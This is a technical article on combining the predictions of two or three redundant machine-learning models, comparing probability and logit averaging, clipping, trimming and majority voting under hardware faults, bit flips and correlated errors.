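# Averaging and majority voting for combining the predictions of two or three redundant models

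## What redundant predictions are and how they fail

Modular redundancy is a way to build a computer system that keeps working, or at least stops safely, when one of its parts gives a wrong result. Two or more modules do the same task, and another component compares their outputs or merges them into one. Aerospace and car engineers have long protected ordinary electronics this way. The same method can protect a system that acts on the predictions of a machine-learning model, a program that has learned its task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Each module is then a separate model or one of several runs of the same model. For instance, a car might pass each camera image through three models and accept a traffic sign only if at least two recognise it.

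The combining rule turns the modules' outputs into one output. Averaging and majority voting are the usual choices. On most inputs the modules agree, so both rules give the same answer. The choice starts to matter when one module is badly wrong.

### Two modules detect an error, three can mask it

In dual modular redundancy (DMR), two modules feed a comparator. *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (Flad, Leyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic circuit, in which the comparator raises an error flag whenever the two outputs differ. The mismatch alone does not identify the faulty module. One encryption circuit in the survey responds to a mismatch by holding its previous value until the modules agree again. This stops the error from spreading but does not correct it, so recovery requires an external reset or a supervising controller. According to *Redundancy in fault tolerant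 computing*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Pisa, a two-version system can respond to a disagreement by trying again, moving to a predefined safe state, or relying on one of the versions. Relying on one version is a guess unless other evidence supports it.

Triple modular redundancy (TMR) adds a third module and replaces the comparator with a voter. For single bits A, B and C, the voter computes AB + BC + AC, which equals 1 exactly when at least two of the three inputs are 1. A single faulty module therefore has no effect on the output, which engineers call masking. TMR raises the chance of a right answer from R for one module to 3R² − 2R³ if R is high enough, the modules fail independently and the voter never fails.

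Voting masks a failed module, so a triple with one dead module appears to work normally unless the voter also reports which module was in the minority. The voter is also a weak point because the whole system fails if it does, so some designs triplicate it. This is less of a concern with neural networks, since a voter takes a few lines of code and a network may have millions of parameters, but comparing the networks' outputs is harder than comparing bits.

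### From scores to a class label

A classifier is a model that assigns its input to one of a fixed list of classes. Its last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes.

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n))

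Here z_i is the logit of class i and p_i is its probability. Suppose two modules classify the same picture of a stop sign into one of three classes.

| Class | Module A: logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Module B: logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3.0 | 20.09 | 84.4% | 2.8 | 16.44 | 80.0% |
| Yield | 1.0 | 2.72 | 11.4% | 1.1 | 3.00 | 14.6% |
| Speed limit | 0.0 | 1.00 | 4.2% | 0.1 | 1.11 | 5.4% |

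The class label is the class with the highest probability, which is "stop" for both modules. The confidence is the probability of that class, 84.4% for module A and 80.0% for module B. Converting logits to probabilities discards their overall size and keeps only the differences between them. The label alone also does not show whether the runner-up was close.

A model computes its confidence without measuring how often it is right, so a module that reports 84.4% may be right more or less often than that. The probabilities always add up to 100%, so the model would also classify a picture of a dog as some traffic sign. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, put this at the centre of the safety problem: most classifiers have no "don't know" output, so every input yields either a right answer or a wrong one. Adding a second module lets the system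 be undecided when the two disagree.

### Why agreement has to go by meaning

Classical comparators and voters compare outputs bit by bit. This works for digital logic, where two healthy copies with the same input produce the same bits. Modules A and B disagree by this test because none of their six numbers match, even though both recognised the stop sign.

This difficulty predates neural networks. The Pisa slides describe several converters that digitize the same analog signal. Their outputs can differ in the last bit even when nothing is broken, so bit-by-bit voting is unsatisfactory. The slides suggest instead averaging the three signals, taking their median, or averaging the two most similar.

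Even two copies of the same trained network can give different outputs for the same input. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum. On a graphics processor, that order can depend on what else is running. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four language models under twelve hardware and batch configurations, with random sampling switched off so that each model always chose the most probable next word. In one case, a run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run of the same model on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from that word on. A comparator that requires identical outputs would have raised an alarm, although neither run contained a fault.

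The effect of this rounding noise on the probabilities depends on the softmax step. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, repeated the same prompts 50 times and found that the logits varied by similar amounts whatever the probability, while the probabilities moved noticeably only between roughly 10% and 90%. With two classes and equal logits, softmax turns a 0.1 increase in one logit into a rise in its probability from 50% to 52.5%. If that logit already leads by 5, the same increase moves its probability from 99.33% to 99.39%. So harmless disagreement is concentrated on inputs where a module already gave two classes similar probabilities.

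Bit equality is sometimes achievable. Doran and Reif presented one image 10,000 times to a small network on a programmable chip and got identical scores each time. Yuan and colleagues found that 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all the variation that 16-bit arithmetic had caused, but used more memory and computation. A designer who runs identical copies and only wants to catch hardware faults can accept that overhead and keep the strict test, but the test is useless when the modules are different networks.

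The alternative is to compare what the outputs mean for the task. For a classifier, that can mean just comparing labels. An object detector, which finds objects in an image and draws a box around each, also needs a way to compare boxes. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 5 pixels sideways, share 9,500 pixels out of 10,500, a value of 0.90. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes an airport-sign reader in which a monitor compares the boxes and sign classes from two dissimilar networks in this way. The monitor passes on the first network's output only if the second network's output matches it. The developers set the overlap threshold by experiment.

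That threshold must be loose enough that healthy modules don't trigger alarms, but strict enough that a wrong output doesn't count as agreement. *X-Rel* (2023) describes a voter for image processing that compares only the upper bits of each value. In simulations with injected errors, it produced images 21% to 108% closer to the originals, on a standard similarity score, than a strict TMR voter, which signals an error even at slight differences. But it misses errors when two inputs have the same wrong upper bits. Judging agreement by meaning also allows a wider choice of modules. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) proposes pairing a large accelerator with a cheap, low-precision one, and *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* builds DMR and TMR from a single model that receives slightly altered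 inputs.

### Where wrong predictions come from

How much redundancy can help depends on how many modules a given cause of failure affects at once. The technique was invented to handle hardware faults.

Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, put an image classifier under a proton beam to imitate radiation in space. They fed it pictures from a pool of ten, none of which showed a bird. In one block of 100 pictures, the first 61 answers were right and the other 39 were all "bird". The program kept running and returned an answer every 23 to 24 milliseconds, and neither the system log nor the power readings showed anything odd. A healthy second module would have exposed the fault at the 62nd picture. The experimenters recorded only the labels, not the classifier's confidence, so their data can't be used to test whether trusting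 the more confident module would have settled the disagreement correctly.

Silent faults also occur in ordinary data centres. Meta (2025) estimates that they affect about one in a thousand devices, often because of defects in the silicon. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) found that known defective processors produced a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks for a single chip. The same chips fail repeatedly, and screening does not reliably remove them. *SDCs in the Wild*, by Zheng, Wang and colleagues, reports that standard test programs missed over 60% of the defective devices in a large training cluster.

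Most bit errors do no harm. In *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (2023), typically only 1–3% of deliberately flipped bits corrupted the result, mainly flips in the high exponent bits, which change a number's order of magnitude. But Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, found that one flipped bit could add more than 100 false objects to an image or erase about 90% of the correct detections. A combining rule therefore has to handle rare but severe errors.

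A hardware fault tends to affect only one module if the modules run on separate hardware. But if they read their parameters from one shared memory, a single corrupted value reaches all of them. Running one model twice on the same chip catches a temporary fault, but a permanent defect can corrupt both runs.

Ordinary model errors occur when the hardware works but the model's training did not prepare it for the input, such as a scene with fog or a faded sign. Identical copies all make the same mistake, so the voter receives the same wrong prediction from each. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) gives this as the reason to use modules with different designs or different training data.

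Different designs help less than one might hope. On 10,000 handwritten digits, one of Doran and Reif's networks made 160 errors and another, of a different type, made 42. If the errors had been independent, both networks would have been wrong on fewer than one digit. But they gave the same wrong answer on 19 digits, nearly half of the better network's errors. Two networks that differed only in the numerical precision of their internal signals made 160 and 151 errors, of which they shared 112. A shared error is an input on which two or more modules are wrong together. When all the modules are wrong, no voting strategy can restore the correct answer, because no module gave it, as Nagao and Machida (2026) point out in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*.

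The remaining cause is a manipulated input. An attacker can compute small changes to an image that push a network towards a wrong class, or put a sticker on the sign. Whether the altered image fools every module that reads it depends on how alike the modules are, and attacks built against one network often work on others trained for the same task. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) uses several models against such attacks, and describes general protection against them as an open challenge. If each module has its own camera, tampering with one video feed affects only one module, but a sticker on the sign appears in every camera's image.

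The modules should therefore differ in a way that protects against the failure the designer is worried about. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) matches separate hardware with hardware failures, different kinds of model with the weaknesses of one kind, different software frameworks with faults in a framework, and different sensors with local weaknesses of a model. For example, running three copies of one network on three chips protects well against a defective chip but not against fog, which affects all three copies in the same way.

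### Averaging, voting and abstaining

Averaging computes the modules' average score for each class and picks the class with the highest average. Majority voting outputs the class that more than half of the modules choose. Abstention gives no prediction and triggers a fallback, such as a handover to a human operator or a controlled stop.

The two modules in the table favour "stop" at 84.4% and 80.0%. Suppose a third module, running on a failing chip, outputs "speed limit" with a confidence close to 100%. This is the worst prediction, the one furthest from the truth on this input. Averaging gives it the same weight as each healthy module, while in a majority vote "stop" wins two to one. A system that abstains at any disagreement would stop the car. With only one healthy module and the faulty one, the vote has no majority. How much damage can the worst prediction do under each rule, and how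 does that change with only two modules?

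## How far one bad prediction can move an average

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a faulty module can shift their average by only a limited amount, and the other modules can outweigh it if they support the correct class strongly enough. Logits are unbounded, so there is no limit to how far a faulty module can shift their average.

### The margin condition

Write p_i(k) for the probability that module i assigns to class k. With n modules, the average for class k is

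P(k) = (p_1(k) + p_2(k) + … + p_n(k)) / n

Take the correct class c and any rival k. The margin of module i is m_i(k) = p_i(c) − p_i(k), which is negative if the module prefers the rival. Subtracting P(k) from P(c) gives the sum of the margins divided by n, and the division doesn't affect the sign. So the average is right exactly when

m_1(k) + m_2(k) + … + m_n(k) > 0 for every rival class k.

No margin can fall below −1. In the stop-sign example, modules A and B have margins of 0.802 and 0.746 against "speed limit", and the faulty third module has a margin close to −1. The three margins sum to about 0.55, so averaging still gives "stop", with 54.8% against 36.5% for "speed limit". If the system had only module A and the faulty one, the sum would be negative and averaging would give "speed limit".

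With two classes the condition is simpler, because the rival's probability is 1 minus that of the correct class. The average of three modules picks the correct class when their probabilities for it add up to more than 1.5. If two modules are right, with probabilities a and b for the correct class, and the third gives it only q, the average is right when a + b > 1.5 − q. In the worst case, q is 0 and a + b must exceed 1.5. So one wrong module can overturn two correct ones only if the correct ones give the right class an average probability below 0.75.

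| Probabilities for the correct class | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.01 | 0.403 | Wrong |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.001 | 0.534 | Right |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.99 | 0.657 | Right |

In the top row, one module is 99% confident in the wrong class, which outweighs two correct modules with low confidence and makes the average wrong. In the middle row, the wrong module is 99.9% confident, but the average is still right because the other two modules' confidence is above the bound. In the bottom row, two modules give the wrong class a probability of 0.51 and one gives the right class 0.99, so averaging picks the right class but a majority vote would not.

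With more than two classes, 0.75 is still enough, but a lower value can suffice because the remaining probability may be spread over many rivals. If two modules each give the correct class 0.6 and each of eight rivals 0.05, their margins are 0.55 each, and the total of 1.1 outweighs a margin of −1. Adding modules also lowers the bound. With n modules and two classes, the correct modules must average above n / (2(n − 1)), which is 0.625 for five modules.

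The bound is reassuring only if the healthy modules are confident about the input. They probably are for a clear picture of a stop sign, but for a faded sign in fog both may have a confidence of only 0.6, and then a confident wrong prediction from the faulty module determines the output.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging logits

Many systems average the logits and then apply softmax. With two classes, the result depends only on each module's logit difference d, the correct class's logit minus the other's. The module's probability for the correct class is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). If three modules have differences of +2, +2 and −5, the average difference is −0.33 and the combined prediction is wrong. Averaging their probabilities instead (0.881, 0.881 and 0.007) gives the correct class 0.589, so the combined prediction is right.

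If the third module's difference drops from −5 to −50, the probability average hardly moves, because the module's probability of 0.007 was already close to 0. The logit average falls to −15.3. When the system averages logits, the third module can overturn the two correct modules with a difference just below −4, or about 98% confidence in the wrong class. It can't overturn them at any confidence when the system averages probabilities, because their probability of 0.881 is above the bound.

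Averaging logits is the same as taking a geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling the result so that it adds up to 1. *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) gives the derivation. The logarithm of a softmax probability is the logit minus a term that is the same for every class, so averaging the logits and averaging the log-probabilities rank the classes identically. An average of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean:

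softmax(average logits)(k) ∝ (p_1(k) × p_2(k) × … × p_n(k))^(1/n)

Forecasting researchers call this rule the logarithmic pool and the ordinary average the linear pool. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example in which one forecaster assigns an event a probability of 0.001 and another assigns it 0.5. The logarithmic pool is about 0.03, whereas the ordinary average is 0.25. A single probability of exactly zero makes the whole product zero, whatever the other modules predict, and *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this a veto. Softmax rarely outputs an exact zero, but a probability of one in a million has nearly the same effect.

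An early experiment shows how much a veto can reduce accuracy. In *On Combining Classifiers*, Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998) combined four classifiers of handwritten digits, which alone were right on 90.9% to 94.8% of the digits. Averaging their probabilities raised this to 98.05%. Multiplying them, which picks the same class as the geometric mean, lowered it to 84.69%, worse than any single classifier. On one picture of a zero, the classifiers gave the correct class 0.95, 0.99, 1.00 and 0.00, so the average is 0.735 and the product is 0. The 0.00 came from a classifier that was sure of a wrong answer, not from a hardware fault.

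Kittler and colleagues also showed why small probabilities make a product sensitive to errors. An error in one module's estimate changes the product by a proportion equal to the error divided by the probability being estimated. If a module reports 0.01 when it should have reported 0.02, the product halves, but the sum changes by only 0.01.

With only two modules and two classes, the arithmetic and geometric means give the same class label, as Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel (2001) proved in *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules*. The probabilities still differ a little. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, calculate an arithmetic average of 0.55 and a geometric one of 0.57.

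People still average logits mainly because it often works better when no model is broken. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, Burenko and Vetrov (2026) combined between two and eight networks that classified short clips, some from the sound and some from the picture. Logit averaging was the most accurate method at every ensemble size. Probability averaging was the least accurate, although correcting each network's overconfidence beforehand closed part of the gap. On a separate image task with two networks, the typical gap between the ensemble's confidence and its accuracy was 2.4 percentage points with logit averaging and 12.1 with probability averaging, but neither method had a consistently smaller gap on the clips.

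*HEDGE* (2026), a detector of AI-generated images, averages the logits of five models because softmax squeezes large differences together, so that logit leads of 5 and 10 both become probabilities above 99%. This squeezing loses useful evidence when the models are working correctly, but it also limits how far a faulty model can move an average of probabilities.

In *Robust Federated Inference* (2025), Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues tested COPUR, an earlier defence that tries to repair corrupted logits before combining them. Their attack reversed the sign of some models' logits and multiplied them by a constant. When they raised the constant from 1 to 16, COPUR's accuracy on a ten-class image task fell almost to chance. They attribute this to COPUR's use of logits, whose size an attacker can choose freely.

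### What one flipped bit does to a logit

Even without an attacker, one flipped bit can turn a stored logit into an enormous number. A common 16-bit format, bfloat16, has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. The exponent bits encode an integer e, and the value is 2^(e − 127) times a number between 1 and 2. In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) calculate that a flipped fraction bit changes the value by at most half, while a flipped exponent bit multiplies or divides it by 2^(2^p), where p is the bit's position, counted from 0. For the top exponent bit, p is 7 and the factor is 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38.

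The flip multiplies or divides the value, depending on whether the bit was 0 or 1. Suppose the third module in the stop-sign example was about to output the same logits as module B. Flipping the top exponent bit of one logit would give a very different result depending on which logit it was.

| Class | Healthy logit | After the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2.8 | Almost 0 |
| Yield | 1.1 | Not a number |
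| Speed limit | 0.1 | 3.4 × 10^37 |

A flip in the "stop" logit is harmless here because the other two modules keep the average for "stop" highest. A flip in the "speed limit" logit raises the average for that class above 10^37, far more than the logits of any healthy network could offset. Averaging probabilities instead limits the same fault to a margin of −1, and "stop" still wins. The flip in the "yield" logit produces an exponent of 255, which the format reserves for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), the marker for an undefined result. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN. Softmax divides by a sum over all the classes, so all three probabilities become NaN, and the system's output depends on how the programmer wrote the comparison.

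This dependence on the original value also appears inside networks. *TreeFI* (2026) injected 65,536 single-bit faults at each of two bit positions in one layer of a small image classifier. A fault in the same bit had little or no effect on accuracy for some original values and sharply reduced it for others. A test that samples bits while ignoring the values they belong to can therefore miss the harmful combinations of bit and value.

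The cap on a module's influence also depends on where the flip happens. A flip after softmax can turn a stored probability of 0.5 into 1.7 × 10^38, and averaging probabilities is then no safer than averaging logits. The combining rule should check that every value is a finite number between 0 and 1 and that each module's values add up to about 1. A module that fails this check is faulty, so the system can leave it out.

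Integer outputs limit how far one bad prediction can move the average, even without a check. One flipped bit in an 8-bit integer changes its value by at most 128. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) rates integer formats as far more resilient than floating-point ones for this reason, but warns that the scale factor used to convert the integers back into real values is often itself a floating-point number.

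### Why no set of weights makes an average safe

One might hope to fix the logit average by choosing better weights. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this can't work. They studied computers that train a model together by averaging their proposed updates, but the algebra applies to any list of numbers. Let the rule be F = λ_1V_1 + … + λ_nV_n, where V_i is module i's output and none of the weights λ_i is zero. If module n can output anything at all, it can make F equal any target U by outputting

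V_n = (U − λ_1V_1 − … − λ_(n−1)V_(n−1)) / λ_n

If two correct modules each output a logit difference of +2, a third module with equal weight can force the average to −1 by outputting −7. If its weight is 0.1 and the others have 0.45 each, it must output −28. Reducing a module's weight therefore means that only a larger fault can do the same damage, but one flipped exponent bit can produce a value more than thirty orders of magnitude larger than either number. Calculating the output needed for a specific average requires knowing the other modules' outputs, which an attacker may know. A random fault only has to be large enough and have the wrong sign to reverse the sign of the average.

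Statisticians measure this weakness with the breakdown point. *Robust estimators*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, defines it as the largest fraction of the data that someone could change by any amount without making the estimate arbitrarily large. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the idea to Frank Hampel's 1968 work. The mean has a breakdown point of 0 because one bad value can make it arbitrarily large, while the median of three values can tolerate one.

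Neither result contradicts the 0.75 bound, because both assume inputs of unlimited size, while valid probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. But limiting how far the average can move doesn't guarantee the right class. Dhasade and colleagues give an example with three modules whose probabilities average to 1/2 for one class and just under 1/2 for another, so an arbitrarily small shift in the wrong direction changes the answer. The condition therefore has to concern margins.

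### Weighting, trimming and clipping

Weights help when one module is predictably worse than the others. *The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) describes an unweighted average as vulnerable to weak networks and sensitive to overconfident ones. A weighted average of probabilities picks the correct class when the weighted sum of the modules' margins is positive. Suppose there are two classes, the weights add up to 1, and the wrong module has weight w. The others are certain to overrule it when their weighted average probability for the correct class exceeds 0.5 / (1 − w). This threshold is 0.75 for three equally weighted modules and 0.625 when w = 0.2.

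Reducing one module's weight increases the weight of the others, though. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the system tolerates a failure of the weak module more easily, but if a strong module fails, the other two must average above 0.833. *HEDGE* combines two groups of models at 7:3, then combines the result with another group at 7:3, so one group has 49% of the total weight. In a probability average with those weights, the remaining groups would need to average above 0.98 to overrule it, and if it had 50%, they could never be sure of overruling it.

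Tammet and colleagues show that weighted averaging gives a correct probability when exactly one of several alternatives applies and each weight is the probability that its alternative is the one. A designer can estimate such weights from past performance, but they contain no information about a fault that began a second ago. Blanchard and colleagues note of their proof that setting the bad module's weight to zero would cancel the fault, but that the system would first have to know which module is bad.

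For logits, Tammet and colleagues derive a more specific correction. If a module's log-odds are always k times too large, dividing them by k removes the error exactly. In the example with +2, +2 and −5, if the third module's log-odds are known to be twice too large, its −5 becomes −2.5 and the average becomes +0.5, which has the correct sign. This corrects consistent overconfidence, but it doesn't help with a corrupted value of 10^37.

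Trimming drops the highest and lowest values for each class before averaging the rest. With three models, this leaves only the median, so trimming is a separate method only for larger groups. Dhasade and colleagues tested it on a 100-class task with 17 image classifiers, four of which they corrupted.

| What the four corrupted models output | Plain average | Trimmed average |
|---|---|---|
| Full confidence in the class with the least support overall | 66.6% | 74.9% |
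| Full confidence in their own most likely wrong class | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Values optimised to mislead the combined output | 39.2% | 44.9% |

Trimming helped most when the corrupted outputs were far from the others. It was slightly harmful when they were plausible mistakes, because trimming also discards good evidence. The same researchers proved a condition under which a trimmed average is certain to pick the class that a plain average of the uncorrupted outputs would have picked. For 4 corrupted models out of 17, the guarantee requires that class's lead to exceed about 5.6 times the spread among the uncorrupted models. Since the lead can't be more than 1, the guarantee only applies when the uncorrupted models already agree closely.

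Clipping replaces any value beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. Clipping the three logit differences at ±3 turns −5 into −3 and raises the average to +0.33, which gives the correct prediction. A wrong module can subtract no more than the limit from the sum, so two correct modules outweigh it if their clipped differences add up to more than the limit.

Clipping the raw logits is unsafe, because only the differences between them affect the probabilities. Logits of 103, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as 3, 1 and 0, but a limit of 10 would make all three equal and erase the prediction. A safer method is to convert each module's logits to probabilities, raise any probability below a floor up to that floor, and average the logarithms. With a floor of 1%, the faulty module in the stop-sign example can favour "speed limit" by at most ln(100), or 4.6. Modules A and B favour "stop"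 by 3.0 and 2.7, a total of 5.7, so "stop" wins. With a floor of 0.1%, the limit rises to 6.9 and "speed limit" wins. A floor adds little when averaging probabilities, because they already lie between 0 and 1. A 5% floor only lowers the two-class bound from 0.75 to 0.725.

Clipping can also happen earlier, inside a module. *RangeGuard* stores a short code with each block of memory that records the numerical range of every value. If a fault moves a value into another range, the memory controller replaces it with a typical value from the original range. With this protection, a small language model tested by Ko and colleagues kept its accuracy with up to one flipped bit in a million, whereas a single flip in a critical position harmed the unprotected model. This protection only covers memory faults, so it does not correct a wrong prediction from a module that is working normally.

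The limit on each module's logit determines how much the modules' confidence affects the clipped average. With a loose limit, the result is the ordinary logit average, which is sensitive to extreme values. As the designer tightens the limit, more modules reach it, and differences in confidence among those modules disappear. If there are two classes and the limit is so tight that every module reaches it, each module adds or subtracts the same amount, so the clipped average is equivalent to a majority vote.

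## What a majority vote ignores, and why it needs an odd number of models

A majority vote uses only the modules' class labels and ignores the probabilities behind them. With three modules, A, B and C, a program can find the majority in at most three comparisons. If A and B match, it outputs their label. If they differ but C matches one of them, it outputs C's label. Otherwise there is no majority.

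In the stop-sign example, the faulty third module therefore loses the vote no matter how confident it is in "speed limit", even if a flipped bit has raised its logit to 10^37.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) extends this to inputs that change slightly. If more than half of an odd number of models give the same label for every variation of an input within some distance, the vote also gives that label for all those variations, whatever the remaining models do. Three such models out of four are also enough, since they are still more than half. The theorem guarantees only that the vote is stable, so if their shared label is wrong, the vote is wrong for every variation.

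The drawback is that a lone correct module has no effect either. With the earlier probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.99 for the correct class, the vote is wrong. Raising either of the lower ones to 0.51 would correct it, but raising the third module's confidence would not. With 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01, the vote is right, although the average was wrong.

### The accuracy of two-out-of-three voting

Suppose there are two classes, each module is right with probability p, and the modules' errors are independent. All three are right with probability p³. Exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any one of the three can be the wrong one. Balasubramanian and Prasad (2016), in *A Fault Tolerance Improved Majority Voter for TMR System Architectures*, add the two cases to get the accuracy of the vote:

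p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

At p = 0.9, the vote is correct with probability 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. If each module errs with a small probability e, the vote errs with probability 3e² − 2e³, or roughly 3e². For example, if each module is wrong on 1% of inputs, the vote is wrong on about 0.03%.

Subtracting p from the formula gives the gain over a single module:

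3p² − 2p³ − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The last factor is zero at p = 0.5, where the vote is exactly as accurate as one module. The vote is more accurate than one module when p is above 0.5 and less accurate when p is below it. The gain is largest near p = 0.79, at 9.6 percentage points.

Balasubramanian and Prasad don't consider the break-even a practical concern, because hardware modules usually have a reliability close to 0.9. But a classifier's accuracy varies more from input to input, and the formula has to be applied to each kind of input separately. Suppose each module is right on 99% of clear images and 30% of foggy ones, and a tenth of the images are foggy. Each module's overall accuracy is then 92.1%, and applying the formula to that figure gives 98.2% for the vote. But the vote is right on 99.97% of the clear images and 21.6% of the foggy ones, or 92.1% overall, which is almost no improvement.

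The mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) objects that jurors may be right more often than not in general, but not when a seemingly honest witness is lying. The same objection applies to the foggy images.

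Repeated runs of one language model can fall below the break-even on a large share of hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested voting among up to 64 answers from small models on the 198 science questions in the GPQA Diamond benchmark. Voting made the result worse on 56.6% of the questions for one model family and 65.7% for another. One of the two was barely better than guessing even before voting, so these figures are weak evidence about strong modules on easy inputs. They are still a reason to measure accuracy on difficult inputs before relying on the formula.

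### Why a second or fourth module adds no accuracy

With two modules and two classes, both are right with probability p² and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)². Otherwise they disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.9, that means 81% right, 1% wrong and 18% tied. A system that must always answer has to settle the ties somehow. If it tosses a fair coin, half of them come out right, and its accuracy is

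p² + ½ × 2p(1 − p) = p² + p − p² = p

Two equally accurate modules, with a coin flip to break ties, are exactly as accurate as one. If the modules have different accuracies, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan show in *Are Two Better than One?* that the combined accuracy is the average of the two. Pairing a module that is right 95% of the time with one that is right 85% of the time gives 90%, five percentage points less than the better module alone.

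Four modules are right outright if at least three of them are right, and they tie if exactly two are. There are six ways to pick those two, so with a coin for ties the accuracy is

p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) + ½ × 6p²(1 − p)² = 3p² − 2p³

The p⁴ terms cancel, leaving the formula for three modules. *An application of simple majority rule to a group* (Ben-Yashar, 2022) proves that the same holds whenever an odd number of equally accurate voters gains one more of the same accuracy. The proof is based on when the extra vote can change the result. With three modules of accuracy p, the extra vote comes from a fourth module of accuracy x.

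- If only one of the three is right, the group was going to be wrong. A right vote from the fourth module creates a tie, which the coin settles correctly half the time.
- If exactly two of the three are right, the group was going to be right. A wrong vote from the fourth module creates a tie, which the coin settles wrongly half the time.

In every other case the three are unanimous and the fourth vote changes nothing. The net change in accuracy is therefore

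½ × 3p(1 − p)² × x − ½ × 3p²(1 − p) × (1 − x) = 1.5 × p(1 − p)(x − p)

Adding a fourth module that is exactly as accurate as each of the other three doesn't change the group's accuracy. The fourth module helps only if it is more accurate than the others, and then only slightly. Adding a module with 95% accuracy to three with 90% raises the group's accuracy from 97.2% to 97.9%.

Ben-Yashar also covers groups whose members all differ in accuracy. An even group that breaks ties with a coin toss is as accurate, on average, as the odd group left after removing one member at random. So a designer with four unequal modules loses no accuracy by removing the weakest, if errors are independent and the four would otherwise break ties with a coin toss.

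Feld and Grofman (1984), in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, treat the coin as an extra voter that is right half the time, so two modules and a coin form a group of three. Replacing the coin with any module that is right more than half the time improves the group, even if that module is weaker than the other two. With two modules at 90% and a third at 70%, the group's accuracy is 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.7, or 93.6%.

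### Why an even number suits a system that can abstain

All of this assumes the system must answer every time. If it can abstain on a tie, a fourth module becomes useful. Lam's *Theory and Application of Majority Vote* tabulates how often a strict majority is right for groups of two to ten. The figures below are for p = 0.9 and two classes.

| Modules | Votes needed | Right | Wrong | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
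| 2 | 2 | 81.00% | 1.00% | 18.00% |
| 3 | 2 | 97.20% | 2.80% | 0% |
| 4 | 3 | 94.77% | 0.37% | 4.86% |
| 5 | 3 | 99.14% | 0.86% | 0% |

Going from three modules to four cuts the accepted error rate from 2.8% to 0.37% and lowers coverage from 100% to 95.14%. Two modules also make fewer accepted errors than three, but they leave 18% of the inputs to the fallback. That is too many if the fallback takes a lot of time or resources, but a system that can simply take another picture may prefer two modules.

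Half of the ties among four modules come from inputs that the first three would have got right, and half from inputs they would have got wrong. Each half is 2.43% of all inputs, so for every wrong prediction that the fourth module removes, the system also loses a right one. Breaking ties with a coin toss therefore exactly cancels the benefit. Abstaining is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong prediction outweighs the benefit of avoiding the fallback, as it usually does in safety-critical systems.

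Lam saw this pattern in seven programs that read handwritten digits from US mail. Each program read between 93.88% and 97.05% of 2,711 digits correctly. Lam combined them in all 120 possible groups of two or more. Even-sized groups tended to have fewer right answers, fewer wrong answers and more rejections than odd-sized ones. Adding a program to an odd group can only turn narrow majorities into ties, and adding one to an even group can only break ties. This holds whether or not the errors are independent, although dependence changes the size of the effect.

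In 1997 Lam and Suen also analysed the effect of adding two modules to a group. Going from two to four mainly raises the share of right answers, from 81% to 94.77% in the table. Going from three to five is better at reducing errors, which fall from 2.8% to 0.86%. These figures depend on good modules. In Lam's table, four modules with p = 0.7 get only 65.17% right answers, fewer than the 70% of a single module, because so many inputs end in a tie. Four modules that need three votes give more right answers than one module only when p is above about 0.77.

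An odd group can also abstain if the system requires more than a bare majority. Parhami calls this a supermajority in *New Designs for Voting Networks Based on the Boyer-Moore Majority-Finding Algorithm*. If three modules are each right with probability p = 0.9 and must all agree, the group is right on 72.9% of inputs, wrong on 0.1% and undecided on 27%. With five modules and a four-vote requirement, those figures are 91.9%, 0.05% and 8.1%.

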